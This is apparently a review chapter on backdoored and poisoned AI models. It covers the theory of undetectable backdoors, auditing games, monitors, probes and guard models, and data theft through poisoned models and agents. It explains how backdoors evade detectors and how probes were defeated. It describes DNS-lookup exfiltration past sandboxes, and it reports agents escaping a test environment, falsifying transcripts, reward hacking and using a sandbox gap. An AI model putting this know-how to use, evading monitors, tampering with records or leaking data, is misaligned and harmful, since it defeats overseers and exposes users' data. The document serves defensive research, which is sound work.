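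Scale may be a bigger obstacle. Khilar cites a study of detectors that classify small fine-tuned add-ons to a model as clean or poisoned. The detectors' score fell from a perfect 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion; guessing would score 0.5. In a passage Khilar quotes, the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, also reports that weight analysis works best on smaller models for which clean references exist and is much less reliable on large, complex ones.

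### A test of human auditors

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which four teams of people, rather than an automatic detector, investigated a model that had learned to exploit systematic errors in reward models and to hide this. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a copy of the model and its training data in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so that others could try their own methods. The hidden objective was a general tendency without a planted trigger, so the game is closer to an audit for a secret loyalty than to a search for a backdoor.

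All four teams examined the same model, which did have a hidden objective, so the game could not measure how often auditors wrongly flag an honest model. That would require auditors to examine honest models too, without knowing which were which. Anthropic has since held a blind auditing game with three models it trained to sabotage the company's work. It did not train them to hide the sabotage, so they should be easier to catch than a model from a careful attacker.

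### Backdoors that no efficient auditor can detect

Better detectors may find many of the backdoors that current ones miss, but not all. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some attackers can plant backdoors that no practical test will find, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

They consider a classifier that answers yes or no. An honest training procedure produces a classifier h, while a malicious one produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can make a slight change to any input that reverses h̃'s answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test D that runs in a reasonable time,

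|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]|

is negligible, where D = 1 means that the test raises an alarm. Such a test raises an alarm almost exactly as often for honest models as for backdoored ones. "Reasonable time" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved different results for auditors with different access.

If one-way functions exist, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that a black-box auditor, who can only query the model, can't detect. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. To plant the backdoor, the attacker must be able to modify the finished model. Without the attacker's secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored models give different answers. Even someone who has seen inputs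 that trigger the backdoor can't use them to make new ones. But an auditor who inspects the weights may well see the added machinery, because this construction doesn't disguise it.

Certain networks with a single hidden layer can contain backdoors that an auditor provably can't detect, even with all the weights and the training data. One version of the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. Another assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern involving only a few of the many variables in noisy data, a problem called sparse PCA. The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses, so a customer could check every other part of the training and still receive a backdoored model.

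A customer could supply the random numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the trainer used them and followed the agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing the proof takes considerably more work than training the model. The proof also helps only if the customer specified the whole procedure, so it doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model.

They also prove that anyone can convert a neural network into a slightly larger one that gives the same answers but that ordinary gradient-based training doesn't change at all. Fine-tuning such a network can't remove a backdoor, but it can't teach the network anything either, so a customer who tried it would have good reason to be suspicious.

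#### Extensions to modern networks

The networks in the white-box theorem are much simpler than those in use. Several papers from 2026 try to close the gap.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the sparse PCA result to pretrained image classifiers, including vision transformers. Its backdoors worked on more than 93% of triggered images in a standard dataset and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three existing detectors, tested on nine combinations of network and dataset, averaged 0.12 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

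Their theorem compares the backdoored model with a clean model whose weights contain added random noise. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that no ordinary training process produces such a clean model. The objection matters in practice because an auditor who has the original weights can compare the two files. Eggen and colleagues' own attack on image classifiers does not use a noisy model for comparison, but they only conjecture that their backdoors are undetectable.

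*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a stronger guarantee for a class of deep networks. According to Khilar, even auditors with full access to the weights and unlimited computing power could not reliably detect the backdoor, because the backdoored and clean models are too similar statistically.

Theoretical results also exist for language models. Work by Kalavasis and colleagues covers neural networks in general, including language models, but relies on a cryptographic technique that is still impractical. Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote backdoors directly into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Without the key, no efficient auditor can trigger such a backdoor, even with access to the weights. Eggen and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the backdoor fully undetectable. An auditor might see that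 something is wrong with the model but be unable to discover what the backdoor does.

These results concern attackers who construct weights or control the randomness of training, so they don't imply that every backdoor is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces.

### Why poisoned labels cannot hide a condition

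Kaneko's theorem favours the defender when the attacker can only poison data. The theorem holds because installing a trigger condition V through labels is a way of learning V.

The attacker begins with a sample S of m inputs, each labelled with V(x), which is 1 if the input satisfies the trigger condition and 0 if it doesn't. Training on S produces a poisoned model, Train(S). Let B(Train(S), x) be 1 if the backdoor fires on input x and 0 otherwise, and define

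h(x) = B(Train(S), x).

Like V, the function h assigns 1 or 0 to every input, so it can serve as an estimate of V. It is wrong only when the backdoor itself errs, at rate ε₁ on triggered inputs and ε₀ on ordinary ones. Therefore

Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁).

If the attack works well, both rates are low and h is an accurate copy of V. The procedure uses no information about V except the m labels, so a defender with m labelled examples from the same source can rerun the procedure and expect an equally accurate copy. For the backdoored shop assistant with ε₁ = 8% and ε₀ = 0.2%, a copy would be wrong on about 4.1% of inputs if half of them contained the trigger.

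The proof also implies that if a condition is too complicated for any efficient procedure to learn from examples, no efficient procedure can install it through labels. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the key would also have to reach the model through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and gave the attacker and defender the same number of examples. Random guessing would score 50%.

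| Trigger condition | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The size of one number at a secret position in a list | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A secret calculation on the whole list, chosen to be hard to learn | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| A sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| A writing style | 79% | 80% |
| A statistical pattern across many words | 90% | 88% |

The first two rows give the range over the four models, and the others give averages. With the hard calculation, the poisoned models classified 82–87% of their training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. They had memorised the examples without learning the rule, so the attacker could not have used new triggers.

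#### Where the defender's examples would come from

The proof assumes that the defender already has labelled examples, and access to the weights doesn't provide them. A defender who can recognise the payload can label any input by running it through the model and seeing whether the backdoor fires, but still needs inputs that contain the trigger. If one ordinary message in ten million contains it, the defender would have to go through about 2.5 billion messages to collect 250 that do. A sample of ordinary messages is no substitute, because a classifier that labelled every message "no trigger" would be almost perfectly accurate on it but would never detect a trigger.

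Kaneko tried to get round this with Piccolo, an existing search method that proposes likely triggers. Kaneko then tested each proposal on the poisoned model and labelled it by whether it produced the payload. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear together. When the trigger had one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

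This success seems to conflict with Hughes and colleagues' finding that gradient-based search never recovered a trigger. The results probably differ because the successful search targeted one fixed sentence, Kaneko's payload, which few inputs other than the trigger would produce. Many of Hughes and colleagues' models could be jailbroken in other ways, so their searches could find many inputs that jailbroke the model but weren't the trigger.

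Kaneko's theorem is most useful after an incident. Investigators who have collected some triggered inputs can learn the general trigger condition and block new variants, and the theorem guarantees that cryptography cannot prevent this.

#### Which attackers each theorem covers

Kaneko's theorem is compatible with those of Goldwasser and colleagues because it doesn't cover suppliers or insiders who write the weights or control the random numbers. It also leaves out attackers who design the training inputs themselves around a secret key, although Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has gained cryptographic protection this way.

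Paul Christiano and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem, in which the attacker chooses a backdoored function and the defender must recognise a triggered input when it arrives. According to Kaneko's summary, the defender can succeed if the class of possible functions is efficiently learnable. If the attacker may choose any function that a reasonably small circuit can compute, there is no efficient defence in general, assuming strong methods of hiding how a program works are possible.

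### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

If some backdoors are undetectable, a defender can treat every model as though it had one. Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper includes a method that works on any classifier without inspecting it. The defender makes several copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, and averages the classifier's answers. If the attacker's change to the input is much smaller than the noise, the original and altered inputs get almost the same average, so the backdoor has no effect.

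The averaged classifier is nearly as accurate as the original if the correct answer rarely changes between similar inputs. More noise protects against larger triggers but reduces accuracy further, and an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a trigger that exceeds it. The method suits images and other numerical data but is hard to apply to language models, where a trigger may be a whole phrase and random changes to a text can alter its meaning.

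Goldwasser and colleagues extended the idea in 2025 with theoretical work on "oblivious" defence, or removing backdoors without first detecting them. Kaneko considers this the natural approach when a defender can't obtain representative triggered inputs. It complements Kaneko's theorem, which is useful only when the defender has those inputs.

Attempts to remove backdoors have had mixed results. Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which deletes parts of a network, hoping that a backdoor occupies less of the network than general knowledge does. Removing half of the attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, reduced the success rate of backdoors that unlock harmful answers from about 21% to 10%. The models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. For backdoors that changed the tone of answers, pruning half of the network lowered the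 success rate from 46% to about 26% and the knowledge score by about a quarter. When the researchers removed 90%, the knowledge score fell to chance, but the success rate rose to between 61% and 81%.

A detector may find the right trigger without showing which weights to repair. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. The changes that revealed the trigger were a by-product of the training and did not make the backdoor work. An edit based on the recovered token removed the backdoor, but none of the alternatives Khilar tried did.

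## Why monitoring in use misses a poisoned model

The operator of a model in use doesn't have to guess what activates a backdoor, as an auditor does, because sooner or later the attacker or an unwitting user supplies the trigger to a system that the operator can record. But the operator can still miss it, even with complete records, because triggered requests are rare and often look routine. This can make a poisoned model low in "monitorability", which the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to mean how far people can work out, from a system's behaviour and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working properly.

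### What the operator sees

An operator can record a model's inputs and outputs and, for an agent, its tool calls. An operator that holds the weights can also record the model's internal activity, but a customer who uses the model through an online interface can't.

The inputs may contain nothing odd, because a trigger can be ordinary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that it can be the current year. It can also be the subject of the question. For example, one model that Hughes and colleagues had poisoned disparaged the management style of a carmaker's owner when asked about the company's factories.

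Outputs can look just as ordinary. In an example from Anthropic, one of the *Sleeper Agents* models completes a function that saves a user's message to a database. The secure and insecure versions are very similar, and a reviewer can spot the flaw only by knowing about SQL injection, in which a database runs text typed by a user as a command. Outputs can also carry stolen data hidden in ordinary text. Tool calls are hard to judge too, because a software agent has many legitimate reasons to contact an unfamiliar server. The auditing model that Lai and colleagues tried mostly flagged the wrong transcripts.

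Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Monitors that read this reasoning outperform those that see only actions, according to *Monitoring Monitorability*. But the reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

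### Why a good detector produces mostly false alarms

Suppose one request in 100,000 contains the trigger. A detector catches 99% of triggered requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, 10 contain the trigger, and the detector catches 9.9 of them on average. It also flags about 10,000 ordinary requests, so its precision is about 0.1%. In general,

precision = r · t / (r · t + (1 − r) · f),

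where r is the share of requests that contain the trigger, t is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of ordinary requests that it flags. When r is tiny, the only way to get good precision is to make f tiny too.

| Triggered requests caught | Ordinary requests flagged | Correct alarms per million requests | False alarms per million requests | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
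| 99% | 1% | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 78% | 1% | 7.8 | 10,000 | 0.08% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |

The rates in the second row come from a real monitor, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, this flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The monitor looks for misuse by customers, which is much more common than one request in 100,000, so its precision on misuse is far better than the table suggests. Misuse is also usually easier to recognise than a backdoor, so the monitor's catch rate on backdoors could be far lower.

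A detector with low precision can still be useful. If the service handles a million requests a day and staff read 100 random alarms from the first row's detector each day, they have about a 9% chance of opening a correct one on any given day. Their chance of opening at least one within a month is 95%. But if the attacker uses the trigger only once, staff have about a 1% chance of opening that alarm.

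Staff also have to recognise a correct alarm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. Reviewers are probably more likely to make this mistake after closing many false alarms.

Combining detectors helps if they make different mistakes. Two independent detectors with the first row's rates would both flag 98% of triggered requests but only 0.01% of ordinary ones, which raises precision to about 9%. If both tend to flag the same odd but harmless requests, the gain is much smaller.

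### Guard models

A guard model is a classifier that screens another model's inputs and outputs for harmful content. Anthropic runs such classifiers in real time on its generally released models to block activities such as malware development. A guard model has a good chance of catching harmful answers unlocked by a backdoor, because it screens the content regardless of what triggered it. It is unlikely to catch a slanted product recommendation or a transfer to the wrong account, since nothing in the text is objectionable.

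Monitoring also has to be running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not cover contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report as saying that its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running. Neither case involved poisoning, but an attacker who knew of such a gap could use a backdoor there.

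An operator also needs a reason to trust the guard model. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, note that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and propose that outside evaluators test whether those monitors deserve trust. If the guard and the model it watches come from the same poisoned model, the same trigger might affect both. In the extreme case, a poisoned model would be judging itself. A backdoor in a guard model is feasible, since some of the models Hughes and colleagues poisoned labelled harmful messages as safe whenever the trigger was present.

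### Detectors of unusual inputs

Other detectors look for inputs that the model handles strangely, regardless of whether the content is harmful. Hughes and colleagues describe two kinds. One looks for abnormal processing inside the model. The other makes small changes to the input and checks how stable the prediction is, since a strong trigger may produce the same payload whatever the surrounding text says.

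Neither needs a list of known triggers. However, unusual but harmless text, such as pasted error logs, rare languages and typing mistakes, can cause false alarms, and a busy service receives plenty of it. A trigger that is a common topic may not look unusual.

A detector may also have been tested on far too few answers to show that its false-alarm rate is low enough for live use. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) proposes a related detector that compares a model's answers with a safe baseline. Its test used one model and 40 answers, half of them triggered, and the payload was a fixed hostile sentence that any reader would notice. Even with no false alarms on the 20 ordinary answers, the true false-alarm rate could still be 14%. By the 3/N rule, showing that the rate is below 0.001% would take about 300,000 ordinary requests without a false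 alarm.

An audit can suggest what these detectors should look for. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* was tested on an open copy of a sleeper agent. The phrases it ranked highest were close to the trigger, although none of them produced the payload. An operator could search its logs for similar wording.

### Probes that read internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes for the *Sleeper Agents* models from as few as two short texts:

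1. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by the answer "yes" and once by "no".
2. They recorded the activity at the last token in a middle layer. This gave two long lists of numbers, h_yes and h_no.
3. They subtracted one from the other to get a direction, d = h_no − h_yes.
4. They scored each new prompt x by how far its activity lay along that direction, h(x) · d.

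The score separated prompts that would make the model write insecure code from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 50%. The two texts contained neither the trigger nor the payload. The probe works before the model has written anything, so an operator could block the answer. The method also worked on several base models and on the backdoor that printed a hostile sentence. In a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, it found no difference between the two kinds of prompt.

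Even so, if triggered prompts are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. An AUROC of 99.3% means that, on average, 0.7% of ordinary prompts score higher than a triggered one, or 7,000 in every million. If a few hard-to-detect triggered prompts cause most of the errors, the typical one would rank much higher. The operator also has to choose a cut-off without any triggered examples to test it on.

The researchers were surprised that such a crude method worked, so they tried 1,000 random directions for comparison. Most performed poorly, but the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. Triggered and ordinary coding questions evidently produced very different activity in the model, perhaps partly because of how the researchers had planted the backdoor. The researchers therefore doubted that probes would work as well on a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour. *Detecting strategic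 deception with linear probes* raises a similar concern, that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. The first doubt is less serious for poisoning, because an attacker does plant the behaviour, but a different planting method might leave a weaker signal.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents the 2024 result as an example of what probes can do. Henry reports that Bailey and colleagues later reduced the share of cases that a probe caught to zero, but only with access to the probe or control over the model's training. A model supplier controls the training, but someone who can only publish web pages has neither. The interpretability company Goodfire built probes that detect, in real time, reward hacking (cheating to earn a reward in training). Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) is evidence that probes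 use little enough computing power to run live, but it is only weak evidence about planted backdoors.

### What Anthropic runs in production

As of December 2026, Anthropic uses monitors in production that work by translating a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey, writing for the company's interpretability team, says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

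One of these tools, the natural language autoencoder, is built from two copies of the model under study (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One copy turns a piece of internal activity into a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. In a test audit of a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with the tool did better than agents without it.

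Most of the protection against a poisoned model currently comes from measures other than monitoring it in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers sandboxes, after-the-fact review of transcripts, and blocking classifiers for internal use, and rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low.

Mickens (2026) argues in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* that monitors which depend on a model's words, or on concepts defined in words, can never be completely sound, because the model computes with numbers that words capture only imperfectly. A monitor that misses some attacks can still be worth running. Mickens recommends adding taint tracking, which follows the model's output through the rest of the system and keeps it out of places chosen in advance, whether or not anyone has detected a backdoor. For example, a shop could let its assistant write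 to customers but prevent anything it writes from changing the account that receives payments.

### Telling sabotage from error

Models that haven't been poisoned also write insecure code, invent facts and choose the wrong tool. Suppose a poisoned model gives insecure answers to 5% of ordinary coding requests and 50% of requests that contain its trigger. If one request in 100,000 does, only about one insecure answer in 10,000 comes from the backdoor. An investigator who examined insecure answers one at a time would mostly find ordinary mistakes.

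Repeating a suspicious request is more informative. The investigator can run it 20 times unchanged and 20 times without the suspected trigger. At the rates above, the first set would contain about 10 insecure answers and the second about one. Running both sets on an earlier version of the model would show whether an update introduced the difference. If nobody suspects a particular trigger, the investigator can rerun the request with one part removed at a time, including the standing instructions and any attached documents.

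A clear difference shows that the behaviour depends on a condition, but it doesn't show that anyone planted it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, much like the models with a German backdoor. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes how the tool helped researchers find the training data responsible. To prove sabotage, investigators would also need to know who supplied such data and whether they intended the effect.

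### What an investigation needs afterwards

The Hugging Face breach shows how missing records limit an investigation. Henry recounts that the evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, the agents had successfully falsified some passages. These changes were small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better forgeries. It also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was no longer available even to its own researchers.

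An operator should therefore store logs where the model can't write to them. The logs need to include everything the model received, because the trigger may have been in a retrieved document or a tool's reply. Keeping or reviewing only a sample is risky, since a 1% sample has a 1% chance of including a trigger that the attacker used once. Before the summer's incidents, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact.

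The operator also has to record in each log entry exactly which weights produced the answer, and keep those weights. Saved checkpoints from training can then help investigators date a backdoor. If the backdoor persists once it appears, they can test the middle checkpoint, rule out half of the sequence and repeat, which takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 checkpoints. Checkpoints also make recovery possible. In February 2026, Anthropic found signs of reward hacking in Claude Mythos Preview's training, discarded three days of it and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

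Investigators may have to rerun a request many times to reproduce the payload, because models choose their words partly at random. If the payload appears in 2% of attempts, they need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They also need the recorded replies from outside tools, since the attacker's server may have disappeared. Anthropic is investigating its own incidents partly by rerunning models with targeted changes to their environment.

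Henry points out that recording all of a model's internal activity isn't feasible. An operator who has the weights and the exact text the model processed can recompute that activity later, apart from small rounding differences, and apply probes that didn't exist at the time of the attack. A customer who rents a model can save their requests and the model's answers, but can't rerun the requests once the provider withdraws that version.

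## Stealing data through a poisoned model

A poisoned model can expose its original training data, the private data a customer later fine-tunes it on, and the documents and credentials it handles in use. The first two leave traces in the weights, and an attacker who can query the finished model can try to recover the data. The documents and credentials are held only in the model's context, the text it is processing at the time, and not in its weights, so they reach the attacker only if the model sends them out in a tool call or in something it writes.

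### The original training data

Even unpoisoned models memorise some of their training data. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a record queries the model to find out whether that record was in the training set. The answer can itself be sensitive. For example, if a hospital trained the model on participants in a drug trial, a person's presence in the training set suggests a diagnosis. In a data extraction attack, the attacker recovers training text they did not already have.

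*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that adding poisoned data to a training set makes both attacks easier. The poison has to make the model's behaviour depend on whether the target record is in the training set. Adding copies of the record would not work, because the model would then memorise it whether or not the original was there. The paper illustrates this with a simple classifier that labels an item by a majority vote among the most similar training examples. The attacker adds examples that split the votes nearest the target evenly between the right label and a wrong one, then adds one more wrong vote slightly further away. If the original record is in the training set, it casts the deciding vote for the right label, and otherwise the extra wrong vote decides.

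The results are less clear-cut for neural networks, but poisoning can still make it easier to tell whether a record was in the training data. With eight poisoned images in an image classifier's training set, the attack identified 59% of the target images that were in the set, compared with 7% without poisoning. In both cases, it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the images that were not in the set.

For data extraction, the researchers planted a random six-digit number in about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia text and trained small versions of GPT-2 on it. The attacker ranked all million possible numbers by how likely the model found them. The researchers measured the leak as

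exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret),

so each extra bit halves the number of guesses. Average exposure was 7.4 bits without poison. It rose to 9.2 bits when the attacker added 64 poisoned passages, about 0.3% of the data, and to 11.4 bits when the attacker could also choose the text that came just before the secret. In this last case, the median number of guesses fell from 9,018 to 230.

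The experiment used small models, and few outsiders could control what someone else writes before a secret. An outsider would also struggle to supply 0.3% of a modern pretraining corpus, though the experiment doesn't show whether a larger corpus would need proportionally more poison.

### The customer's fine-tuning data

A model supplier is in a better position to steal data, because the customer brings private data to a model that the supplier has already prepared. Two papers from 2024, both called *Privacy Backdoors*, showed different ways to exploit this.

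Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, considered an attacker who has a list of records and wants to know which ones a customer holds. For language models, the attacker makes the model memorise the whole list before releasing it. The customer's fine-tuning then reinforces the records in its dataset, while the model tends to forget the others. The table shows the share of the customer's records that the attack identified when it wrongly flagged 1% of the records the customer didn't hold.

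| Records in the fine-tuning data | Unpoisoned model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Invented personal details | 24.2% | 96.3% |
| Personal details from a public privacy dataset | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| Invented medical records | 2.4% | 93.3% |

Suppose an attacker checks 1,000 people, 10 of whom are in the customer's data. At the rates in the second row, an attacker using the poisoned model would correctly identify about 9 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 10 others, so nearly half of the people flagged would be in the data. With the unpoisoned model, only about 5% would be. The main test used a small model, with 125 million parameters, and repeated each record ten times in the fine-tuning data, which makes memorisation easier. The customer would have had little reason to suspect poisoning, because after fine-tuning the poisoned model predicted ordinary text as well as the clean one.

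In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) tampered with a model's weights to capture whole training examples. Some of the altered weights change once, in response to a training example, then switch off and keep a copy of that example until training ends. The researchers recovered dozens of images and sentences from fine-tuned classifiers this way. The attacker must be able to read the final weights, so a customer who never shares its fine-tuned model is safe from this version. Feng and Tramèr also reconstructed data through queries alone, but only from simple networks.

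#### Recovering customers' questions from language models

A later attack worked without access to the model's weights. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. It made each model repeat questions from its training data when a user gave a certain instruction. They then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 new examples, as a customer would. Given the instruction, the fine-tuned models repeated questions from the new examples, which an attacker would not have seen. The attack recovered up to 76.3% of these questions word for word, and up to 94.9% when the attacker knew their opening words.

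The attack works because several popular fine-tuning programs train a model by default to predict users' questions as well as the answers. The model therefore memorises the questions, and the attacker can use the backdoor to retrieve them. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on general tests. Longer fine-tuning increased the leak because the model saw the private questions more often.

*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that steals passwords, access keys and similar strings, which are harder to extract because they are rare and look random. The attack uses program code that comes with an open model and runs during fine-tuning. This code corrupts the training itself, unlike ordinary malware packed in a model file, and makes the model memorise any secrets it encounters. In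 the standard test, the attacker later recovered more than 98% of them exactly by querying the model. Training on a computer with no internet connection doesn't prevent the theft, because the attacker extracts the secrets only after the customer puts the finished model online.

### Protecting fine-tuning data

The simplest protection is to remove credentials and unnecessary personal details from the data before training. This takes work, will miss some of these details, and can't protect questions that are themselves valuable. A customer could also train the model only on the answers. That should prevent most of the memorisation that Zhang and colleagues exploited, but the answers may still reveal private information.

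Refusing to run code supplied with a model would stop the attack that Li and colleagues describe, but it would also rule out many models. They found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face need such code. Checksums, which Wen and colleagues recommend, would detect only altered copies of a trusted model.

Customers can also watch for extraction after deployment. When it uses the 50 most common opening words, the attack by Zhang and colleagues collects up to 100,000 answers to very similar requests, which usage limits or a log review might catch. Customers also have the fine-tuning data, so they could block any answer that repeats a training question. This would miss reworded copies and might block harmless answers to common questions.

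Asking a new model to reveal its training data is a less reliable check. One poisoned model output 26.7% of the questions when given an instruction similar to the trigger, compared with 4.6% for an unpoisoned model. But the trigger can be an arbitrary phrase, so a model that reveals little when asked may still be poisoned.

#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these protections with a mathematical guarantee. The training procedure limits each example's influence and adds random noise. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible trained models, the procedure A satisfies

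Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

where δ is very small. A smaller ε, called the privacy budget, gives stronger protection. The formula also limits membership inference, because the share of members that an attacker identifies can be at most e^ε times the false-alarm rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the attacker can identify at most about 0.27% of members. With ε = 8, the same calculation gives 298%, which is no limit at all.

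Developers have nevertheless used budgets of 8 or more, assuming that real attackers learn much less than the formula allows. Feng and Tramèr showed that this is unsafe with an untrusted model, because their tampered models leaked almost as much as the formula allows.

Tight privacy budgets can make the fine-tuned model useless. Zhang and colleagues tested differential privacy on a poisoned 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on mathematics problems. The last column shows roughly how much of each recovered question, counting from the first word, matched a real one.

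| Privacy budget (ε) | Accuracy on mathematics | Average match with a real question |
|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 14.0% | 50.9% |
| 100 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 0.9% |

Even ε = 100 stopped this attack, although the privacy guarantee is meaningless at that level and another attack might still succeed. The noise apparently kept the model from memorising the questions, but it also kept it from learning much mathematics. The model was poor at mathematics to begin with, so the loss of accuracy could be smaller on other tasks. Training also took about 1.5 times as much time and memory.

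### Sending data out through tool calls

An agent can leak data while it works, because it can read private information and contact other computers. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned agents that handled customer service requests or carried out tasks on websites. When a trigger appeared, the agents sent the user's personal details or request to an outside server. With only 2% of the training records poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time.

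An attacker can poison these records without supplying them. Developers often create them by recording a stronger agent as it carries out tasks. Boisvert and colleagues planted prompt injections in the websites and tools that this agent used, so it leaked data while the developer was recording it. A second model trained on the recordings then learned to leak data whenever the trigger appeared, without any further instructions. The customer service agent leaked data in every triggered task when 5% of the records were poisoned, and the web agent did so in 91.7% of triggered tasks when 2.3% were poisoned.

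The backdoor also survived fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples. Its success rate stayed above 90% in customer service and near 100% on websites, though half the data used to train the starting model was poisoned.

Boisvert and colleagues stress that the poisoned agents completed more tasks than the original models, which would make the poisoning look beneficial. As with the poisoned security tool, it is fairer to compare them with agents fine-tuned on clean data.

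#### Checking each action

Two guard models did little to stop the leaks. The better one reduced the attack success rate in the heavily poisoned web agent from 100% to 80.9%, and neither had any effect on the customer service agent. A detector that examined the weights caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless customer service tasks and all harmless web tasks.

Language models used as judges gave mixed results.

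| Judge | Web: attacks caught | Web: false alarms | Customer service: attacks caught | Customer service: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89.1% | 0% | 87.5% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5 | 29.1% | 0% | 23.1% | 34.3% |

Boisvert and colleagues explain that a judge can recognise a leak only if it understands what the task requires. Newer models may be better judges, but they must still check every action, which adds cost and delay.

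#### Limiting where the agent can connect

Letting the agent contact only approved destinations is a more dependable defence, because it works even if nobody recognises the leak. But the restriction has to cover every route out. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) tested a poisoned 8-billion-parameter model in a sandbox that blocked all outside traffic except domain name lookups, which computers use to find each other's addresses. The model still leaked a secret, because lookups can carry data to a server the attacker runs.

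Researchers have found the same gap in commercial sandboxes from OpenAI and Amazon. An OpenAI research agent that nobody had poisoned also found it during training and used it to consult an outside chatbot.

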